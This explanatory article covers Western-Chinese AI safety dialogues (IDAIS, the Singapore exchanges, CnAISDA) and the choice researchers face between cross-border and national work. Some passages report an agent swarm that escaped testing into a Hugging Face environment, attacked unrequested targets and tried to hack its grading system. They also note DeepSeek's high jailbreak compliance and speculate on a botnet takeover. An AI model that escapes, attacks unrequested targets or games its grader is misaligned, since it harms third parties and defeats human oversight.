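# International scientific dialogues between Chinese and Western AI safety researchers

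## What the dialogues are and what choice a researcher faces

The international scientific dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) safety are meetings at which researchers from China and Western countries discuss the dangers of advanced AI and try to agree on how to reduce them. They began in October 2023, when a small group of scientists met at a country house near Oxford and signed a joint statement. In 2025, Singapore's government started hosting a larger gathering that produces a shared list of research priorities. That same year, a group of Chinese institutions formed an association to represent China in talks with the bodies that other governments had created to study AI risk. Meanwhile, American and Chinese companies are competing to build the most capable systems, and the US government limits the chips that China can buy. A researcher who wants to make AI safer must therefore choose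 whether to work inside the Western system, inside China's, or on projects that join the two.

### The risks under discussion

The talks mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, note that experts often link catastrophic risks to these systems in particular. Some of those risks come from people who misuse AI, for example to attack a power grid or develop a pathogen. Others come from the system itself, such as loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, according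 to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and behave in the ways that people intend. It is the main technical answer to loss of control, but it does little against misuse, because a system that does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants. The dialogues therefore also discuss rules, such as red lines. A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show, or that must stop its development or release if it appears. An example would be a system copying itself onto other computers without human approval.

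Several governments have asked an AI safety institute (AISI) to help check whether systems have crossed such a line. An AISI is a government-backed body that studies, and often tests for, risks from advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up the first ones, whose staff test companies' models for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. The American body is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is called the AI Security Institute.

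### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one" and unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments "track two". Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts, as China-US Focus explains.

In May 2024 both main kinds of dialogue took place in the same week. American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their governments' first official dialogue on AI. Experts with close ties to the two governments held a longer and more detailed exchange in Thailand, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the podcast *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve.

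Official talks resumed only in 2026. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the US now had a dialogue with China on AI (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, The Straits Times, 2026). In November he said that the two sides would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, The Straits Times, 2026).

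In the same Brookings conversation, Hass asked R. David Edelman what people without any authority could add to this. Edelman, another former official, has spent seven years in a track-two dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. He answered that officials lack the time to discuss a single issue for a hundred hours. Outside experts, he said, can explore where policies might overlap and leave both governments free to deny any part in the outcome. He also conceded that track two can never claim more access than track one. Deniability makes frank talk possible, but it also weakens the format, because governments can ignore a result as easily as they can disown it.

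### The three channels

The oldest channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists, each ending in a signed statement. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Nineteen people signed the first statement, but only four of them listed affiliations with Chinese institutions.

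That meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, according to the organisers' own release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The Ditchley Foundation was one of the partners. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably through confusion with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened there the day after the release. The error matters a little more than most wrong place names because the summit was track one and the scientists' meeting was track two. A list of past events on FAR.AI's website, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the meeting to 31 October 2023, but that is the date of the release, in which CHAI said that the scientists had met "earlier this month".

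FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, organised the first dialogue with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop it, then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series, which has become the best-known scientific channel between the two countries. The forum was at first legally and financially part of FAR.AI but had become fully independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board in a personal capacity. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Private philanthropy pays for at least part of its work. *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, a page in the Packard Foundation's grants database, lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

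The meetings last two to four days. Participants discuss the risks, then draft and sign a text. At several meetings they have then presented it to senior figures, including Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and policymakers in Venice, among them Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) reported that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the most recent dialogue, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026.

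Singapore's channel is larger and its output is more technical. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments attended the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*. The exchange produced the Singapore Consensus, a jointly written list of technical AI safety research priorities. The *International Scientific Exchange 2026* page of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) dates the first exchange to May 2025, when the Consensus was published. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who contributed to the Consensus, told Euronews (2025) that the AI summit in Paris that February had left the false impression that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

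The second exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) set out the updated list in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. IMDA, the government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, shared the secretariat with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance, and the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that Tegmark heads. The contributors, who all took part as individuals, included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, and an official from India's technology ministry. Because so many officials took part, the exchange looks closer to track 1.5 than to track two, whereas ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications,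 classifies the first two IDAIS statements as track two in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

The third channel, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. An international network of such institutes had formed without China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), and the association gave China a body to represent it. Its founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It held its launch event on 11 February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor and government adviser, introduced it there as the Chinese side's representative in dealings with AI safety institutes worldwide, according to a 2025 report on the event by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International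 Governance (I-AIIG). The association does not fit neatly into either track. Its leaders say that the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues find that claim credible but the exact relationship unclear. They also saw few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do.

| Date | Event | Place | Hosts and organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First IDAIS | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation |
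| 10–11 March 2024 | Second IDAIS | Beijing | Safe AI Forum, then a FAR.AI project |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Third IDAIS | Venice | Safe AI Forum, with the Berggruen Institute |
| 11 February 2025 | Launch event of CnAISDA | Paris | CnAISDA's member institutions |
| 26 April 2025 | First Singapore exchange | Singapore | Government of Singapore |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Fourth IDAIS | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
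| 17–19 April 2026 | Fifth IDAIS | London | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| 18–19 May 2026 | Second Singapore exchange | Singapore | IMDA, with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute |

Many of the same people take part in all three. The four founders of IDAIS and Xue Lan all sit on the fourteen-member steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Yao spoke at CnAISDA's launch event in Paris. He also opened its closed-door meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, which drew more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Tegmark signed the first IDAIS statement and also spoke in Paris. This overlap helps continuity, but it makes agreement between, for example, an IDAIS statement and the Singapore Consensus weaker evidence than it looks,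 because some of the same scientists worked on both.

### Three ways to work

An ecosystem here means the laboratories, universities, funders, regulators and rules of the country or bloc where a researcher works. Someone who commits to the Western ecosystem might join the safety team of a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a university group such as CHAI, or a government body such as the British institute.

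Someone who commits to China's ecosystem might work at Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The last two already evaluate models, and Singer and colleagues report that Chinese evaluations cover risks ranging from catastrophic ones, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, to outputs that the government thinks harmful to the national image. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that developers in China must register most new public-facing models with the government and get them through many tests before release, and that the rules mainly address political and social harms. A "safety" job in China may therefore include much work that a Western alignment researcher would not recognise as part of their field.

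The remaining option is work that spans both. The Safe AI Forum and Concordia AI employ people to do this full time. MATS, a research training programme, also offers newcomers fellowships with the forum on subjects such as standards for reporting AI incidents and protocols for managing a crisis between countries.

The options overlap. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang all hold posts at home and travel abroad for a few days at a time, a way of collaborating that takes little time for researchers who are already well known. A doctoral student lacks that reputation and may have to choose between spending three years on a joint project and spending them close to a leading laboratory's models. So whether the dialogues succeed cannot by itself settle what that student should do.

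### What the answer depends on

The dialogues' statements may overstate how widely scientists agree. People who accept an invitation to a meeting on extreme AI risk probably worry about it already, so their signatures are weak evidence of what colleagues who didn't attend believe. Chan argues that Chinese leaders and company founders worry much less than Americans do about AI as a threat to human existence, partly because they think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off. But he sees shared fears about cyberattacks and systems that escape control. If the agreement is confined to a few dozen senior figures, a researcher who crosses the border will find fewer partners than they would expect from the statements.

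Researchers also have to consider what they can share without doing harm. *Topics for Track IIs*, an issue brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that a conversation could spread knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive power, or reveal how capable one side's systems already are. Casper and Mindermann, however, hold that research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, meaning that a developer or country gains from sharing it even with a competitor. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. A cross-border researcher has more to work on if more safety research falls inside that area.

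Whether governments listen also matters. ITU states that track-two dialogues have informed later official negotiations, but such influence is hard to prove because officials who adopt a position that scientists recommended may have reached it on their own. Official support also doesn't always mean that officials share the scientists' concerns. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backs CnAISDA largely to gain a place in global discussions, and less because it fears catastrophe.

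Finally, a researcher needs to know what the rules allow, and they have been tightening even as the official dialogue has revived. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output. Beijing rejected the accusation. On 16 November, two days before the leaders' gathering in Shenzhen opened, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Such measures probably affect joint experiments more than conversations at conferences, because the experiments require computing power and access to the models.

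## The case for working across the border

People who favour joint work argue that the United States and China face the same accidents whoever is ahead, and that scientists can prepare for them better together. They don't expect the rivalry between the two countries to end. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue Lan said in April 2026 at a public discussion Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill about AI as a threat to human existence, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. The panel also included Max Tegmark and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

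### A danger that crosses borders

In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes how AI problems in one country could affect the other. She warns that AI may give small groups the means to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons that once required a state laboratory. She also fears that governments will mistake a malfunction for an attack. For example, if a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company's network without anyone having ordered it to, American officials would have little time to work out what had happened. They might retaliate if they already distrusted Beijing.

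In September, Xiao returned to the subject with a real but much milder case. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Xiao takes this as a sign that countries need each other when AI fails unexpectedly. The incident is at least as good an argument for open models, since anyone can use one without speaking to its developers.

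Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has made the same case in broader terms. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries stay at odds and turn advanced AI on each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Tegmark, who is more pessimistic, told Sanders that if companies press on without regulation, the chance of ending civilisation as we know it is probably a lot higher than 20%. The argument for cooperation doesn't depend on that figure, because cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders whether or not anyone loses control of an AI system.

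A shared danger gives each country a reason to care how the other builds AI. It doesn't by itself show that their scientists should work together, because each country could protect other countries by making its own systems safe.

### Safety research as a global public good

Part of the case for working across the border is that AI safety is a "global public good", as the IDAIS founders and their co-signatories called it at Venice in 2024, according to Noema. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can shut others out. A stable climate is the usual global example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Its sixteen authors include researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, as well as Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI.

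If a team in Berkeley finds a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers, a laboratory in Beijing can use the method at little extra cost and without depriving the team of it. Economic theory predicts that the world will produce too little of such research, because a developer pays the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. It can also hope to use whatever its competitors pay for. Governments face the same temptation to free-ride, and the usual remedy is to agree on who will contribute what.

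Blomquist and colleagues also note limits to the comparison with the climate. Computing power and specialists are scarce, and whoever has them can keep them from others. Some safety methods also make a system more capable, which gives a government a reason to keep them secret, so not all safety research is of mutual interest. Blomquist and colleagues add that a great power may pay for a public good alone if its own benefit is large enough.

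A researcher choosing where to work can stay at an American laboratory and still share safety results with China by publishing them, which requires no visa or joint project. The public good argument therefore supports open publication at least as strongly as it supports collaboration. Collaboration adds information that papers leave out, such as which tests failed and why, and whether a method that works on one country's models also works on the other's.

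### Why a lead is not enough

American and Chinese developers are close enough in capability that neither country can count on being the only one with dangerous systems. Xiao mentions the shock in Silicon Valley at how near Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the best American models. Even if an American laboratory won the race with a perfectly safe system, slightly weaker Chinese systems could still exist, and the same would hold in reverse if China won.

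Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The numbers are illustrative, and it may be hard to tell how much a technique adds to safety or capability. Sheehan would start by sharing approaches to testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. He also expects useful results to come from China, where frontier safety research is a newer field but researchers have been inventive with less computing power.

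Americans who oppose regulation often reply that China doesn't care about safety, so restraint would only give it the lead. *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion article by Tse published in Time in August 2025, called this reasoning dangerous. It pointed out that China's national emergency plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics, that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. The papers are the article's best evidence, because each one has authors whom a foreign researcher could work with. The removals are weaker evidence, since China's rules mainly address political and social harms.

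Tegmark attacked the same excuse on Capitol Hill. Speaking of chatbots that may harm young people, he said it "makes absolutely no sense" to "legalize this kind of evil for profit because China", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). His point is a good reason to regulate at home, but a country can do that without talking to anyone abroad.

Xue goes further and denies that the United States and China are in a race. He sees a worldwide contest to build the best model that is also safe, and he wants the two countries to set up "safe zones" where their scientists can develop standards and protocols together. His description of the contest is hard to reconcile with American chip controls, but the case for cooperation doesn't depend on it. Sheehan assumes the two countries are rivals. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces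 risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and they share information when both benefit.

Chinese scholars have their own conditions. In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges on incidents and testing methods to be mutual, and warns that China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the US alone had defined. In the same collection, Xiao calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommends narrow topics where the two countries' interests plainly overlap.

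### Relationships that predate a crisis

Three Americans with backgrounds in security and policy went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to talk about loss of control over AI. One was a retired FBI agent who had twice served on the National Security Council staff, and another had been the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report that some of their most substantive conversations took place in hallways and over meals. They describe this work of trying out ideas and getting to know people as the foundation that serious official dialogue requires.

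Part of the groundwork is clarifying terms. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a proposal to cooperate on AI *anquan* might refer to preventing accidents, keeping out hackers or protecting the state. Xiao says unofficial talks have spent time on terminology for reasons like this. If officials first discovered such a misunderstanding during an emergency, they would have no time to sort it out.

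Sheehan disagrees with much of the talk about trust between the two superpowers, which he thinks is unrealistic at present and also unnecessary. He wants confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks. But an American official who doubts Beijing's intentions may still know, through colleagues, a Chinese scientist who will answer a technical question honestly.

The strongest reason for a researcher to begin early is that nobody can build ten years of acquaintance in the week after an accident, or by publishing papers. But these relationships will be of little use if the researchers can't reach the people in charge. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap": companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments decide what to do in a crisis.

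### How unofficial talks should work

On 31 October 2023, the day CHAI released the first IDAIS statement, three researchers published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who organise such meetings. One of them, Fynn Heide, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The guide focuses on meetings where mostly technical experts from at least the US and China discuss catastrophic failures of alignment. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) hope that participants will leave better informed and more concerned, and will then press their own institutions to act. They also see the meetings as a step towards treaties or a global regulator.

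Most of the influence is expected to come from what participants tell their own organisations privately afterwards. A public statement also helps. Developers may skip a costly precaution because they assume their foreign rivals will skip it too. That assumption becomes harder to defend when experts from both sides sign the same text, because developers on each side learn that the other side's experts share their worries.

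Much of Guest and colleagues' advice aims to stop a meeting from turning into a negotiation in which people repeat fixed positions. They suggest that organisers include technical questions, which tend to have clearer answers than political ones, and split a deadlocked group into smaller ones. They also recommend the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Funding, they advise, should come from politically neutral sources. They recall that the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, lost credibility in America because they took so much money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom people thought biased towards communism.

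They also recommend neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but IDAIS has met twice in China and three times in European countries allied to the US. Full balance is hard to achieve because most of the other countries with many AI experts are American allies. By the authors' count, India is the only one of the ten leading producers of AI research, apart from the US and China, that is not a clear American ally. All this advice is more informed judgement than tested method. It rests on three earlier sets of meetings, handbooks that mainly concern violent conflicts, and the authors' own experience, which they admit included little direct contact with AI safety dialogues.

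Talks can also do harm. Arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe implies that it could be very powerful, and a listener may conclude that their own country should build it faster. The authors have repeatedly met people who reacted this way. Careless technical discussion could also leak methods for building more capable systems, although the authors think the added risk is small, because researchers who want to share such methods can already publish them.

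Their remaining worry is that participants will lose influence at home by appearing to deal with an adversary. Sanders faced something like this when Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", and a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same. Concordia AI noted that within weeks Bessent was describing planned AI talks with China as one of the main achievements of Trump's visit to Beijing. Unlike a senator, a young researcher who needs a security clearance may not be able to wait for the mood in Washington to change.

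Propaganda is another danger. In the early years of Pugwash, the Soviet government hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy and tried to direct what its delegates did there.

### The Pugwash precedent

Advocates nevertheless treat Pugwash as their best precedent. In 1955, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet to discuss nuclear weapons, and the first conference took place two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Noema credits the meetings with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as well as conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In a 1972 draft report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a Pugwash participant, listed six agreements that he thought had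 grown out of Pugwash proposals.

The best-documented chain of events led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista reconstructed it in *Unarmed Forces*. American scientists had come to believe that missile defences would make both countries less safe. They expected each side to build more warheads to overwhelm the other's defences. In a crisis, each would also be tempted to strike first, because its own defences would then have to stop only a weakened reply. The Americans put this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of that year. Soviet participants had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, who later agreed to the limits.

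Historians disagree about that final step. Little evidence survives that the scientists appealed to the leaders directly, and the leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials during the negotiations. They may also have doubted that missile defences would work, in which case they gave up little for a diplomatic success. Evangelista thinks that such motives would not have been enough without the scientists. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, notes that the organisation is hard to study because its conferences were private and its structure is complex, so the dispute may never be settled. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) cite a distinction between direct and indirect influence on state policy. In the missile case, there is good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds but only circumstantial evidence that they changed their government's policy.

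Public opinion also influenced arms control. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) gives the 1963 test ban as an example and begins its account with the huge American bomb test at Bikini in 1954. Closed meetings on AI cannot produce such public pressure by themselves.

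A more important difference is probably that AI researchers in China and the West read each other's papers and attend the same conferences, while Soviet and American scientists in 1957 had almost no way to discuss nuclear weapons with each other outside Pugwash. A special dialogue on AI therefore adds less than Pugwash did. It may still add a good deal on subjects that people avoid in public, such as how a government would respond to an escaped AI system.

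### Whether the participants already agree

The advice given to organisers partly supports the objection that the dialogues gather people who are already worried. Guest and colleagues tell organisers to choose participants who will "engage constructively" and who want to solve the problem under discussion.

They reason that the positions participants hold at home matter more than whether their views are typical, because participants have to take ideas back with them. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Beijing dialogue, lists the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zhang Hongjiang, and his successor, Huang Tiejun. The academy receives government money and was a leading developer of AI models at the time. A conversation that changes how such people run their institution is worth having even if most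 Chinese researchers would disagree with them.

People who share a fear can also disagree about what to do. In Paris in February 2025, Fu and Yoshua Bengio argued over open-source AI. Bengio feared that criminals would misuse it, while Fu thought openness helps people find and fix flaws sooner, a benefit Bengio acknowledged. Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people with differing views of the other country, so that a meeting doesn't consist only of doves. The Soviet delegate who changed his mind about missile defence shows what a sceptic can contribute. These replies are a good defence of the conversations but a much weaker one of the signed statements, which would impress outsiders more if some signatories had arrived unconvinced.

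### Whether Chinese participants can speak freely

Guest and colleagues accept that participants from Chinese institutions will on average have closer ties to their government than the Americans, and that this may limit what they can say. The Chatham House Rule offers some protection against the press, but less against a government that asks its citizens for a report when they return.

Advocates can point to what Chinese scientists already say in public. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao's warning that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Zeng told Sanders that nobody yet has a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue conceded that China's system for regulating AI still has weaknesses. But Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI to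 stay under human control, so a Chinese scientist who warns about losing control takes little political risk. None of these remarks shows whether the same people could criticise a particular Chinese company or ministry.

Sheehan has a better answer, because it doesn't require anyone to be candid. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", Americans can't simply believe them. But a detailed discussion often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem and worked on safeguards. He admits that this doesn't guarantee they will act.

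Pugwash gives some further encouragement. Soviet participants also had closer government ties than the Americans, yet at a 1967 conference a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them. Their government ties also helped bring the disagreement to the attention of political leaders in Moscow.

Americans also face pressure from employers with secrets to protect and from politicians who object to the meetings. Xiao asks for venues, online or in third countries, where experts from both sides can "openly disagree" without putting their institutions or their future travel at risk. Even there, Chinese researchers will probably speak more freely to Western colleagues about how models fail than about how officials in Beijing would handle the failure.

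## The case for committing to one country's ecosystem

Companies decide how to train a model, which tests to run and when to release it in internal meetings, and mostly their own employees influence those decisions. Government testers also have some influence, because developers show them things that outsiders never see. Both kinds of access depend on trust, which takes years to earn. A researcher who spends much of each year on exchanges with foreign colleagues has less time to earn it, and the foreign ties may arouse suspicion in either country.

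People who favor committing to one country's ecosystem can still disagree about which to choose. One view is that safety work matters most where the strongest models are, which means the United States and, for government testing, Britain. Another is that an extra researcher would make more difference in China, where the models are nearly as good and fewer people work on making them safe.

### Close to the strongest models

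Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a good reason for working at the frontier in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wants AI companies to slow down, but he thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. An extra year or two of such study, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

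His main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading their performance. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If failures like this appear first in the most capable systems, people who want to understand them early need to be near those systems.

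American companies keep the trained parameters of their best models private, so outsiders can study little more than how those models respond to requests. Studying their internals usually requires a job at the company or a special agreement with it. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a Western researcher can download them and study their internals without going to China. For someone who cares most about access, this is a strong reason to choose the West.

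Such agreements may become more common. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access who check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators had started work by November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Western safety work could also help China, because problems are likely to appear in American models first. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and concludes that people should expect today's worries about American models to apply to Chinese models about half a year later. A researcher who finds a fault in an American model and publishes a remedy would then give Chinese developers several months' notice.

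There is less evidence that safeguards spread between countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Abilities may spread more easily than safeguards because copying a rival's coding skill improves a developer's product, while copying its refusals mostly leads to complaints from users.

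### What a lead is supposed to buy

The DeepSeek figures appear in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper from May that describes two possible futures. In the first, the US government has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the output). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it has done neither, and the two countries are almost level.

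Anthropic prefers the first partly because it doesn't want the Chinese Communist Party to have the most powerful AI, which it expects would make repression easier and more thorough. Its example is Mythos Preview, its own model, which can find and combine software flaws without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

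The paper's other argument, which matters more to a safety researcher, is that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. If a safety team asks for three more months to examine a worrying result, a company that is a year ahead can agree and keep its lead, but one that is two months ahead can't. On this view, a Western researcher should want the lead to last because it gives them the time their own work needs.

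Amodei's September essay applies the same reasoning to whole countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". His plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he accepts that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". *2028* also supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts but argues that it will go best while the United States is far ahead. Under this reasoning, talks with China are acceptable but depend on the United States securing its lead first.

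Anthropic would profit from limits on its Chinese competitors, and China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. But Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank with no models to sell, reach similar conclusions in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They also want to extend the American lead, to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in international negotiations, though they are less sure than Amodei that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs.

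### Whether a lead slows the race or speeds it up

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, kept hearing in Washington that the United States could slow down once it was further ahead. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks no lead will ever feel sufficient, because the anxiety has little to do with measurements. Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations for the past year, yet Americans still describe China as catching up, pointing to its electricity, data or engineers. If she is right, the United States will never use the extra time a lead is supposed to provide to work on safety.

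Donald Trump's response to the September essay supports her view. Two days after the essay appeared, he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Companies and governments decide whether a safety team gets the extra time it asks for.

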